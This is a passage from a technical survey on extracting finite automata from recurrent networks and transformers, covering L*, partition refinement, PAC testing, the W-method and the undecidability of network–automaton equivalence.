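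They also studied 40 networks that had learned their targets badly, with an average accuracy of 74–79%. Extraction from these networks did not converge, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Raising the limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds improved agreement on random words by only three to five percentage points, to 81–90%. Meanwhile, the automata grew from an average of 113–141 states to 728–830. L* spent most of this time updating its table after each counterexample, not waiting for the check.

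An extraction is more likely to converge if the network has learned a small regular language well, and in that case the small DFA that L* finds early on is usually nearly right anyway. The high success rates of converged extractions therefore come partly from this selection of easy networks, and we can't credit them entirely to the equivalence check.

### Other methods and what makes them stop

Methods that choose the partition in advance always finish given enough time, so finishing is even weaker evidence that the automaton matches the network. Weiss and colleagues tried one such method on their 180 networks. They clustered 5,000 sampled states of each network, built a DFA from the clusters, repeated this for seven numbers of clusters and kept the DFA that agreed best with the network on 1,000 test words. For GRUs with five-state targets, the agreement was 99% or more. For five of the six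 groups of LSTMs with five-state targets, it was only 79% to 87%, although these networks had learned their targets almost perfectly.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested their hyperplane method on 27 LSTMs and 27 GRUs, each trained on one of 27 small regular languages. Of the 54 extracted automata, 48 agreed with their networks on every test word. However, the test words were no longer than those the check itself can cover, so the test is hardly independent and can't reveal errors on longer words.

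Of the 54 extractions, 38 hit a ten-second limit and returned L*'s last hypothesis. The other 16 stopped on their own, and all of them scored 100%. The worst result came from an LSTM trained on binary words whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA needs 32 states for this language because it has to remember the last five symbols. When time ran out, L*'s hypothesis had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of the test words, although the network itself was 99% accurate.

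Wickramasinghe and colleagues don't claim that the automaton is equivalent to the network, although their pseudocode returns "Equivalence" when the search finds nothing more. They write that checking equivalence exactly is undecidable in general, and they aim for a reasonable approximation.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used state merging in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. This method normally starts with a tree that has one state for every prefix of the sample words, then combines states that seem to behave alike. It stops when no more states qualify for merging, without anything like an equivalence query. Merrill and Tsilivis report "faithful" automata for networks trained on all seven Tomita grammars, but these experiments on small benchmark languages don't prove equivalence.

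In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues kept L*-style learning but replaced the equivalence check. They treated the network as a black box and used the current hypothesis to guide the choice of test words, which is more systematic than drawing words blindly. They found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had returned.

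Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, explains that learning algorithms of this kind all return the same model if the check finds every counterexample. The result therefore depends on the check's "strength", meaning how reliably it determines whether a hypothesis matches the system. If two methods return non-equivalent automata for the same network, at least one automaton is wrong. A program can easily find a word on which the two differ, and running the network on that word shows which of them is wrong there.

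Better test words make a wrong automaton more likely to be caught, but the extraction still stops after a finite number of tests without a counterexample. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) used their testing approach in TAYSIR, a competition for extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers, and won first place. They compare L* with KV, another learning algorithm, which proposes about as many hypotheses as the final DFA has states. A user can therefore stop KV early and keep a usable approximation that has not converged, which makes sense when the network's behaviour isn't regular and so no DFA is equivalent to it.

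### Transformers

Researchers have also begun to extract DFAs from encoder-only transformers. They again use L* and an abstraction, which they build from the transformer's internal representations of words. The abstraction is less well justified for transformers than for recurrent networks. If two words lead a recurrent network to exactly the same state vector, adding the same continuation to both will produce the same output, because the next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol.

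An encoder-only transformer processes the whole word at once and recomputes its representation when a symbol is added, so it doesn't carry a state from one symbol to the next. Two words could in principle have the same representation and still get different answers after the same symbol is added to both. Even a cell containing a single representation would then lack well-defined transitions, so splitting the cells more finely would not be enough to make the abstraction correct.

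## Is it better evidence if finer partitions keep giving the same automaton?

So far, convergence has meant that L*'s hypothesis matches one abstraction of the network. It can also mean that extraction keeps producing the same automaton as the partition of the network's state space gets finer.

Getting the same automaton from finer partitions seems to be stronger evidence than a single match. A finer partition makes the program sample network states that it skipped before, and often run longer words, so each refinement is another chance to expose a mistake. Omlin and Giles got different DFAs from one network at different values of q, so agreement between partitions isn't automatic. If a DFA stays the same through several refinements, that suggests it reflects the network rather than the partition.

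In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen warned against such conclusions, arguing that sensitivity to initial conditions and the choice of what to measure can each produce finite-state descriptions that the underlying system does not have.

### Nearby states that drift apart

Extraction methods usually treat nearby network states as equivalent, but two states are equivalent only if every continuation of the input gives the same outputs from both. In a system that is sensitive to initial conditions, closeness is poor evidence of this, because nearby states move apart exponentially until they have spread over the whole region the system visits.

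Kolen demonstrated this on a network with three tanh units, which outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand states within a ball of radius 0.01, all with output A. After one step, all gave B. Their outputs first differed at the seventh step, and after fifty steps the states had spread out fully. An observer who treats the ball as one state would extract a nondeterministic machine, in which the same input can lead from one state to several others, although the network is deterministic. A finer partition would delay this split but not prevent it.

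The same thing happens in much simpler systems. One of Kolen's examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so 0.4 becomes 0.8 and 0.8 becomes 0.6. He labels the thirds of the interval A, B and C. A number in A leads to A or B, a number in B leads to A or C, and a number in C leads to B or C. The observer would draw three states with two possible successors each. Another example, x → 4x(1 − x), maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval, so a number in either half can lead to either half.

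Methods that sample one state per cell hide this ambiguity. Suppose the doubling rule is the update of a network with a one-symbol alphabet, which starts at 1/√2 and accepts when its state is above 1/2. Its answers on words of length 0, 1, 2 and so on are the non-repeating binary digits of 1/√2, so no DFA is equivalent to it. Omlin and Giles's procedure returns one anyway:

| Equal cells | States in the extracted DFA | Shortest word it gets wrong |
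|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 symbols |
| 4 | 3 | 6 symbols |
| 8 | 3 | 6 symbols |
| 16 | 5 | 9 symbols |
| 32 | 19 | 24 symbols |

The DFAs from four and eight cells are identical, but further refinement changes the DFA again. Sensitivity to initial conditions therefore makes two matching results unreliable evidence that the extraction has converged. Continued refinement tends to expose this sensitivity, so a DFA that stayed the same from four cells to a million would be fairly good evidence against it.

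### The observer's choice of regions

Kolen's other objection uses the example of a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks the point at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is in the left half and "r" if it is in the right half. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and for a given speed the lengths of the runs differ by at most one. Together, the sequences from points with many different speeds form a context-free language that requires unbounded memory, so no DFA recognises it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, which is more complex, even though the points move exactly as before. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines whether a dynamical system counts as equivalent to a finite automaton.

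This objection matters less for equivalence as defined here. In Kolen's example, the regions supply the output symbols, so changing the regions changes what the observer is describing. A network that accepts or rejects words has its own output function, so the partition doesn't affect which words it accepts. Kolen's languages also come from a population of rotating points rather than a single point.

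The objection is stronger against the idea that the states of an extracted automaton really exist in the network. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) took untrained networks with random weights and fed them strings from a small grammar used in earlier studies. The state vectors still formed clusters, one for each combination of the last two symbols. Each update shrinks the state space, so the most recent symbols largely determine where the state ends up. In this grammar the last two symbols also determine the grammar's state, so the clusters looked like learned grammar states.

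### Testing whether a network's language is regular

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, use refinement to test whether any DFA could be equivalent to a network. They begin with two cells, one for the reachable states that the network accepts and one for those it rejects. They split a cell if the same symbol takes two of its states to different cells, and repeat this until no cell needs splitting. At each stage they draw a machine with an arrow from one cell to another whenever *any* state in the first leads to the second.

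If every cell ends up with only one arrow per symbol, the machine is a DFA, and Blair and Pollack prove it equivalent to the network. The two agree on every word because the network's state must follow the only available arrow at each step, and every cell lies entirely on the accepting or the rejecting side. This argument covers all the reachable states, unlike one based on an abstraction built from a single sample per cell.

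If there are infinitely many reachable states, nobody can carry out the procedure exactly. So Blair and Pollack replaced the state space with a grid of 200 × 200 points, rounded every new state to the nearest grid point, and then repeated the analysis with 500 × 500 points. A finite grid always gives a finite automaton, so they compared the sizes of the largest automata. Similar sizes suggest that the network's language is regular, and a much larger automaton on the finer grid suggests that it is not.

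They trained seven networks with two state units each, one for each Tomita grammar, until the networks classified all their training strings correctly:

| Network | Training epochs | States, 200 × 200 | States, 500 × 500 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | regular |
| N2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | not regular |
| N3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | not regular |
| N4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | not regular |
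| N4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | regular |
| N5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | regular |
| N6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | not regular |
| N6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | regular |
| N7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | not regular |

N2, N3 and N7 remained non-regular after 10,000 epochs. So a network can fit examples of a simple regular language perfectly and still, according to this test, accept a language that no DFA describes. A network can also become regular abruptly. After 371 epochs, the analysis of N4 on the finer grid gave an automaton with 2,564 states. One epoch later, the weights had moved by only 0.004, and the analysis stopped after three rounds of splitting and gave the correct four-state DFA.

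The unfinished machines are also useful. From the early stages of N2's analysis, Blair and Pollack inferred that the network rejects every string ending in 1 or in 110 and accepts every nonempty repetition of 10. These claims cover infinitely many strings, even though no complete DFA was available.

N5 is a less convincing case. Its automaton shrank from 21 states to seven on the finer grid, and Blair and Pollack concluded that the language is regular but the first grid was too coarse to show it. With results at only two resolutions, we can't know whether a third would also give seven states.

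Blair and Pollack call these computations strong empirical evidence, not a formal proof. Rounding replaces the network with a different, finite system, and two grids can introduce the same error. For example, the fading network forgets a 1 after sixteen 0s. On a grid of 41 equally spaced points from −1 to 1, repeated 0s bring the state down from 1 to 0.2. The next update gives 0.178, which rounds back to 0.2, so the rounded network stays above the threshold of 0.1 and never forgets. With 51 points, the state gets stuck at 0.16. Both grids therefore give the same wrong two-state DFA, for "contains a 1". With 101 points the DFA has 15 states, and getting the correct 17 requires a finer grid.

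In this case, the agreement between the two coarsest grids correctly indicates that the network's language is regular, but the automaton they produce is wrong. No finite series of grids can rule out such an error, because the distinction that matters may be smaller than the finest spacing.

### Refining until the machine fits the recorded data

Jacobsson's CrySSMEx (the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) does not require choosing a resolution in advance. It works from a recording of the network's inputs, states and outputs on a finite set of sequences. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici explain in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* that it begins with a single state and estimates the probability of each transition and output from the recording. It splits states whose output or next state is ambiguous, and merges states that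 no recorded continuation distinguishes. When every probability is zero or one, the machine is deterministic and CrySSMEx stops.

Stopping therefore means that the machine has no ambiguity left on the recorded data, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other words. If a symbol is never read in some state in the recording, the machine has no transition for it there. A deterministic machine that fits a finite recording always exists, even for a network that no DFA describes, because in the worst case each recorded network state can be given its own state in the machine.

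Jacobsson and colleagues applied CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word in simple English sentences. They recorded it on 200 sentences of the same form, such as "boys that see girl like woman". An early machine with five states allowed endlessly nested relative clauses, although every recorded sentence contained only one. CrySSMEx stopped at the 38th iteration with a machine that was more accurate but very hard to read. Many of its states were supported by little data. This machine's determinism is much weaker evidence than determinism in Blair and Pollack's exact procedure, which considers every state the network can reach.

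### Networks that count

Some networks yield a different automaton each time the partition is refined by a large enough step, for a reason unrelated to chaos. The language aⁿbⁿ consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so it requires counting, as balanced parentheses do. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe how a network with two state units does this. Its task is to predict the next symbol in a series of such words, so it has to predict a new a exactly when the number of b's equals the number of a's in the current word.

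While the network reads a's, its state moves towards a fixed point, and each a multiplies its distance from that point by about 0.775. The first b moves the state close to a second fixed point, which repels it, and each further b multiplies its distance from this second point by about 1.36. The two factors nearly cancel (0.775 × 1.36 ≈ 1.05), so the state needs about as many b's to move away from the second point as it had a's to approach the first. When it has moved far enough, it crosses a boundary and the network predicts an a.

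No finite partition can capture an ideal version of this counter, because there are infinitely many possible numbers of a's but only finitely many cells. Two different numbers, i and j, must therefore lead into the same cell. Adding i b's completes the first word but not the second, yet an automaton whose states are the cells must accept both or reject both. Finer partitions only raise the depth at which this happens, and near the attracting fixed point, halving the width of the cells separates fewer than three additional values of n. Every resolution therefore gives a DFA that is correct up to some depth, as with balanced parentheses, but is not equivalent to the counter. The DFA can stay the same through several small refinements before it gains another level.

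Trained networks count only approximately. Many of those that learned from words with n up to 11 also handled n = 12 and 13, and one reached 18. A network trained with a different method reached n = 49. Wiles and colleagues note that a DFA with 100 states could describe this performance, but they prefer to describe the network as an imperfect counter, because a DFA for the training words would not explain why the network handles longer ones. Maass and Orponen show in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata, so noise would also limit counting in a physical device.

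### States that merge during training

An extracted automaton can also stop changing during training. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a 100-unit network to report whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s so far, which a two-state DFA can do. They trained the network on all sequences of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data.

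At first the automaton had few states and gave random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence, as if the network were memorising each one. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until all transitions led back to existing states. At the same moment, the error fell for every sequence length tested, reaching zero even at 10,000 symbols. The final automaton still had many redundant states, but standard minimisation reduced it to the correct two.

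Van Rossem and Saxe count two states as merged when the distance between their vectors is less than 1% of the standard deviation of the network's state vectors. The result could be an artefact if the whole state space were shrinking, because more pairs would then fall below a fixed threshold. But they found that the average distance between states never decreased during training, and that all 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every possible future output in the task.

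Merging exactly equal state vectors is always safe, but vectors that are merely close could drift apart, as in Kolen's three-unit network. The tests on very long sequences are good evidence that this does not happen here, but they don't prove it. Not every network that fits the training data reaches this point. With too little data or too large initial weights, the automaton remained a tree, and the networks did no better than chance on sequences of length 100.

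The threshold can also determine the result. For a transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, van Rossem and Saxe report that any significantly larger or smaller threshold gave either a single state or every possible state throughout training. A number of states that appears at only one threshold is weak evidence about the network.

### When stability is real evidence

Kolen's argument has a good reply for networks whose states do not drift apart. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed that a network performing a finite-state computation has to organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal DFA. According to Blair and Pollack, his work also shows that if the network performs the computation robustly, extraction will find the DFA at a fine enough resolution.

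The simplest of their networks, N1, shows why. It accepts exactly the words without a 0. Reading a 0 takes every reachable state into the rejecting region, and reading a 1 never moves a state between the accepting and rejecting regions. Cutting either region into smaller cells only creates equivalent states, which minimisation merges. The two-state DFA is exact, and it stays the same however fine the partition becomes. More generally, if the states contract towards separate attractors and remain well away from the boundaries between them, small differences die out before they can affect the output. We should then expect the automaton to stay the same under refinement, whereas chaos or counting would eventually change it.

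However, the attractors have to be separate. The fading network's states also get closer together, but repeated 0s pull them all to the rejecting side of the threshold, so "1 seen" has no attractor of its own. Rounding created one on the two coarsest grids.

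## How much can be concluded from testing outputs alone?

Every extraction method that partitions the state space needs access to the network's state vectors. Without that access, a tester can only submit words and compare the network's outputs with the automaton's. But these tests work on any network, including a transformer.

One counterexample is enough to show that an automaton is wrong, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) uses the same asymmetry to check networks against a required property. If its method returns a nonempty set of violations, the network certainly violates the property.

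### Why a finite set of tests is not a proof

Vaandrager and Melse (2024) argue in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no finite set of tests proves equivalence by itself. If the longest test has N symbols, a system may behave as expected for the first N symbols and differently afterwards.

The fading network, whose update is h′ = tanh(0.9h + 6x), forgets a 1 after sixteen 0s. Raising the factor 0.9 to 1 increases this to about 150, and the number grows without limit as the factor approaches 1.00335 from below. So for any maximum test length N, some factor gives a network that agrees with the DFA for "contains a 1" on every word up to that length but is not equivalent to it. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because an equivalent network would have given the same answers.

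Even if the tester knows how long the shortest counterexample is, finding it can take far too many tests. Vaandrager and Melse credit Moore's 1956 work on sequential machines with the standard example, the combination lock. Suppose a network accepts a single secret word of length n and rejects everything else, while the hypothesis rejects every word. Each wrong guess rules out only the word guessed. With s symbols in the alphabet, there are sⁿ words of length n, so the tester needs sⁿ queries in the worst case.

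A lock with a ten-letter code from a 26-letter alphabet has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possible codes, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four and a half years. Yet a DFA for this lock needs only 12 states: eleven to count the correct letters so far, from zero to ten, and one for any word that already contains a mistake. A small automaton can therefore be very hard to find by testing.

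State vectors can make the search easier, because a partly correct combination may change the network's state while the answer is still "reject". This may partly explain why the abstraction found deeply nested parentheses that random search missed.

### What random words can guarantee

If an exact answer to an equivalence query is unavailable, the learner can settle for a hypothesis that is probably approximately correct (PAC). Angluin proposed this for L*, and *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) applied it to neural networks. The teacher draws random words and runs both the network and the hypothesis on them. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and if there is none, the teacher accepts the hypothesis.

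Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, sets out how many words this takes. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis and the network differ on a random word. The user chooses the largest acceptable error, ε, and the acceptable risk, δ, of ending up with a hypothesis whose error is larger. If p is greater than ε, the probability that r independent words all miss the difference is less than

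(1 − ε)ʳ ≤ e^(−εr).

For a single test, it would be enough to choose r so that e^(−εr) is at most δ. But L* may propose many hypotheses, and every test is another chance to accept a bad one. The i-th test therefore gets only δ/2ⁱ of the total risk. These shares (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) never add up to more than δ. Solving e^(−εr) = δ/2ⁱ for r gives the number of words for the i-th equivalence query, which the teacher rounds up:

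rᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query takes 369 words. Each later query takes about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth takes 993. The size of the network and the length of the words don't appear in the formula.

With these settings, at most 5% of runs end with the teacher accepting a hypothesis that differs from the network on more than 1% of words. The 5% describes the procedure over many runs, not the probability that a particular accepted hypothesis is bad, which also depends on how often L* proposes bad ones. The 1% refers to words from the distribution the teacher sampled. Mayr calls the method distribution-free because it works for every distribution, but the tests and the error have to use the same distribution.

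The words also have to be independent draws from that distribution. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) makes this point about a detector that looks for violations among the words its learner queries. A violation is hard evidence, but a run without violations gives no PAC bound, because the learner's progress determined which words the detector checked. The same applies to the words that Weiss and colleagues' program runs while exploring the abstraction, so convergence of the hypothesis and the abstraction has no statistical guarantee either.

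The 100 random words that Weiss and colleagues added as a safeguard support a loose bound. If the first hypothesis passes them, the formula with δ = 0.05 gives an error bound of 3.7% on words of up to ten symbols.

Random words alone are often enough for simple languages. Weiss and colleagues also answered every equivalence query with up to 1,000 random words, without abstraction, and recovered all seven Tomita grammars in about ten seconds each. Mayr trained an LSTM on the words over {a, b} that are empty or end in a, and ran the extraction 100 times with various settings. Every run returned the correct DFA, which agreed with the network on all test words.

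### When the tests keep failing

The PAC guarantee applies only if the extraction stops on its own, which it may never do if the network's language is not regular. Mayr therefore limits the number of states and the length of the membership queries. When L* reaches a limit, the procedure returns its last hypothesis, which has usually just failed a test.

We can still estimate the error of such a hypothesis. Suppose it disagreed with the network on k of r random words. Then some set of r − k words shows no disagreement, and there are C(r, k) ways to choose such a set. Allowing for all these choices, Mayr's upper bound on the error, with confidence 1 − δ, is

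(ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k).

One disagreement among 369 words, for example, gives a bound of about 2.4% at 95% confidence.

Mayr tried this on a badly trained LSTM that disagreed with its target DFA on 43% of test words. In 20 runs with ε = δ = 0.05, the extraction always reached its limit of ten states. It returned six different DFAs, with 11 to 13 states each. Each DFA was already known to disagree with the network on at least one word, so none was equivalent to it. Each was still a good approximation, differing from the network on less than 5% of the words in later tests.

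### The distribution decides the verdict

The fading network's two-state DFA is wrong about the words that contain a 1 but end in at least sixteen 0s. How many of these a sample includes depends entirely on how the teacher draws the words:

| Test words | Share on which DFA and network differ | Probability that 369 words show no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 symbols, 0 and 1 equally likely | 0 | 100% |
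| Long, 0 and 1 equally likely | 0.0015% (1 in 65,536) | 99.4% |
| Long, one symbol in four is a 1 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Long, one symbol in ten is a 1 | 18.5% | practically zero |

The teacher almost always accepts the DFA when it tests long words with equally likely symbols. The guarantee holds, since the error is far below 1%, but the DFA is not equivalent to the network. A tester would need about 196,000 such words for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. If one symbol in ten is a 1 instead, the first few words will probably include a counterexample.

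Whatever probability distribution the test words are drawn from, an automaton's error can be however small and the automaton can still be wrong about infinitely many words. Because the probabilities of all words add up to 1, there is some length beyond which all words together have a probability below, for example, one in a million. An automaton that is wrong about every word beyond that length, and right about the rest, has an error below one in a million. Sampling from a distribution that gives every word some probability would eventually find any difference, but the tester would never know whether they had sampled enough words to rule one out.

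Random search had the same problem with real networks in the balanced-parentheses experiment. Nearly every word made by drawing uniformly from 28 symbols has unbalanced parentheses, so the search rarely tested the nested words that were common in training.

Leaving out a whole class of words can hide even more. Da Silva and Yovine extract tree automata, which read nesting as a tree, from networks that read nested structures such as parentheses. An earlier method counted all badly nested words as rejected without running the network on them. For a transformer trained on balanced parentheses, this gave a two-state automaton. When the learner also ran the transformer on badly nested words, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states. The grammars from the two versions still agreed on every well-nested word in the sample, so tests on those words alone could not have shown the difference.

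### Proof from a bound on the number of states

Testing can prove equivalence if we know the maximum number of states the network needs. Suppose the hypothesis has n states, and some DFA with at most m states is equivalent to the network. If the hypothesis and the network agree on every word of up to n + m − 2 symbols, they agree on all words.

We can prove this by sorting the combined n + m states of both DFAs into groups, in rounds. Round 0 has two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. In round k, two states are in the same group if every string of up to k symbols is either accepted from both or rejected from both. Later rounds can split groups but never merge them.

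If one round splits no groups, no later round will. A round separates two states in the same group only if some symbol leads them into different groups. After a round with no splits, the groups are unchanged, so repeating the check gives the same result.

Round 0 separates accepting states from rejecting states, which gives two groups unless all the states accept or all reject, in which case the DFAs are equivalent. Each later round that splits a group adds at least one more, and there can't be more groups than the n + m states, so at most n + m − 2 later rounds can split anything. If the two initial states are still in the same group after that many rounds, no word of any length distinguishes them, and the DFAs are equivalent.

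For the fading network, n is 2 and m is 17, so the bound is 17 symbols, which is also the length of the shortest counterexample. Testing all 262,143 words up to that length would find it. A tester who mistakenly believed that 16 states were enough would stop at 16 symbols, see agreement on all 131,071 words, and wrongly conclude that the test had proved the automaton equivalent to the network.

The number of words also grows exponentially with the bound. Reading the network's weights doesn't offer a shortcut in general. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) considers networks that assign each word a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. For a common type of these networks, it shows that comparing the network with an automaton on a finite set of words is EXP-hard, which rules out any algorithm that is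 fast in every case.

### The W-method

Vasilevskii and Chow independently found that far fewer tests are enough. Their *W-method* comes from conformance testing, where engineers check whether a device or program behaves like a given state diagram. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that a system that passes all the tests and has no more states than the diagram must be equivalent to it. The method extends to systems with up to k extra states, where k = m − n.

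Each test joins three pieces, which Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write as P · I^(≤k+1) · W:

- P contains one word leading to each state of the hypothesis.
- I^(≤k+1) contains every word of up to k + 1 symbols.
- W contains enough suffixes to tell any two hypothesis states apart.

Testing the words in P followed by suffixes from W confirms that the network has at least n different states. Any further states must lie within k symbols of these, because each additional symbol reaches at least one new state until all have been reached. One more symbol covers the transitions out of the most distant states, and the suffixes then check where those transitions lead.

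For the fading network, P consists of ε and 1, and W needs only the empty suffix, since one hypothesis state accepts and the other rejects. With k = 15 there are 196,607 tests, including the counterexample, a 1 followed by sixteen 0s. With k = 0 there are only five tests, ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11, which are exactly the words the program ran in its final exploration before it accepted the wrong DFA. Convergence would therefore have proved equivalence if two states had been enough to represent the network's behavior.

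L* completes the tests for k = 0 every time it fills in a table, because the table's prefixes include P, its rows also cover every one-symbol extension, and its suffixes separate all the hypothesis states. So when L* proposes a hypothesis with n states, the answers already prove it correct for any network that needs at most n states. The equivalence query only has to check whether the network needs more.

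Testing for extra states quickly becomes expensive. For a hypothesis with ten states and an alphabet of three symbols, the numbers are as follows, assuming that W needs nine suffixes, the most it can need:

| Extra states allowed (k) | All words up to n + m − 2 symbols | W-method tests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 581 million | 360 |
| 5 | 141 billion | 98,370 |
| 10 | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 24 million |
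| 20 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹² |

The reduction is very large, but each extra state still roughly triples the number of tests. The combination lock shows that a tester who sees only outputs cannot avoid some growth of this kind. A lock with a ten-letter combination has only eleven more states than the hypothesis that rejects everything.

### Other assumptions about the extra states

Vaandrager and Melse find the interest in these bounds "somewhat surprising", because a tester who sees only outputs usually cannot sensibly justify assuming only a few extra states. One more yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states.

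They instead propose limiting distance, so that every state of the system must be reachable by one of the words in P followed by at most k symbols. They prove that the W-method's tests are also sufficient under this assumption, even though it allows many more states. For a 55-state model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, with 13 possible inputs and k = 2, the assumption covers systems with up to 9,309 states, compared with 57 under the old guarantee.

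Some newer methods use fewer tests but lose this additional coverage. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. Five tests are enough to detect any faulty turnstile with up to three states. But a faulty one with five states passes all five tests and fails on the sequence coin, push, coin, push. All its extra states are one step from a known state, so the W-method's tests for k = 1 would detect it.

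Limiting the distance doesn't help with the fading network. Its extra states form a single chain, one for each additional 0 since the last 1, and the last of them is 15 symbols away from the nearest known state, so the tester still needs k = 15. The states of a combination lock also form a single chain. The new assumption is most useful when the extra states branch out close to the known ones. It is an open question whether trained networks usually have this structure.

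Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of tests by making other plausible assumptions about the system. Some evidence also suggests that systematic tests work well even when the assumptions are false. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues, who deliberately introduced bugs into an airbag controller and a train-speed monitor. The W-method and a closely related method detected considerably more of these bugs than random testing, including bugs outside the assumed limits. However, deliberate bugs in control software may not resemble the mistakes of a trained network.

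The guarantee also depends on the kind of system being tested. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that, for some kinds of system and definitions of correct behaviour, the W-method can miss faults unless testers choose the separating suffixes by a stricter rule. This problem doesn't arise for a network that always gives the same answer to the same word.

There is no justified value of m or k for a network. Finite machine precision limits the number of states, but the limit is far too high to use in a test. Testing can't establish a smaller limit either, because a network with more states could always have given the same answers so far.

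## Can equivalence be decided from the network's weights?

Testing a network's outputs alone can never rule out a counterexample longer than the longest test. If we also know every weight, we can calculate the network's exact state after any word, so whether it is equivalent to a given DFA is a definite mathematical question. The problem is *decidable* if a single algorithm can answer this question correctly in finite time for every pair of network and DFA. If the network computes with exact numbers, the problem is undecidable, even for networks with a very simple architecture and DFAs with a single state.

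### A network that simulates a computer

The proofs rely on Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite program and an unlimited tape for memory. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts. An equivalence test that would let us solve this halting problem therefore can't exist.

Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1995 that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. Marzouk and de la Higuera explain how the network stores the tape. Two stacks can replace the tape, one for each side of the machine's current position, and a single unit can hold a stack of 0s and 1s as the digits of a fraction in base 4. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 17/64. To push another 1 onto it, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 81/256. In base 4, a stack with a 1 on top has a value of at least 1/4, and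 a stack with a 0 on top has a value below 1/12. This gap lets the network read the top symbol without error.

Siegelmann and Sontag's units clip their values to the range from 0 to 1. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) adapts the construction to ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0 and leave other values unchanged. Clipping x gives the same result as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so two ReLU units can replace one clipped unit. The adapted network simulates one step of the machine for each symbol it reads. If the machine never halts, two particular units always have the same value. If it halts after T steps, they differ by 1 at step T and are equal at every other step.

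### From halting to equivalence

The networks that Chen and colleagues study predict the next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting whole words. They have one layer of ReLU units and rational weights, and they compute with exact arithmetic. A softmax function turns their output scores into probabilities for each possible next symbol and for the end of the word. Multiplying these probabilities along a word gives the word's weight, and two networks are equivalent if they give every word the same weight.

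The alphabet in the proof has only one symbol, a. The score for a is always 0, and the score for ending the word is the difference between the two special units. If the machine never halts, both scores stay at 0, so the network continues or ends with probability 1/2 each time. If the machine halts after T steps, the probability of ending rises to e/(e + 1), about 0.73, at step T. This network is therefore equivalent to one that always gives both options probability 1/2 exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that decides equivalence would solve the halting problem.

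The second network needs no memory, and a probabilistic automaton with one state can replace it. Marzouk and de la Higuera use this automaton to prove that equivalence between a network and an automaton is also undecidable. Their network has the same architecture, except that its softmax uses powers of 2 instead of e. The theorem covers deterministic probabilistic automata, and therefore also the more general probabilistic and weighted automata. No algorithm can therefore compute any distance between such a network and an automaton, because the distance is 0 exactly when the two are equivalent.

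Extraction usually concerns networks that accept or reject words. A weighted network can do this with a cut-off c, accepting the words whose weight is at least c. These words form its *cut language*. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that no algorithm can decide whether a DFA and a cut language have a word in common. They rely on another network by Chen and colleagues, in which every word has a weight below 0.12 if the machine runs forever, and some word has a weight of at least 0.25 if it halts. With a cut-off of 0.2, the cut language is empty exactly when the machine never halts. Marzouk and de la Higuera list equivalence between a DFA and a cut language as an open problem, but the same network seems to show that this is undecidable too. Its cut language is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything exactly when the cut language is empty, so an equivalence test would again solve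 the halting problem.

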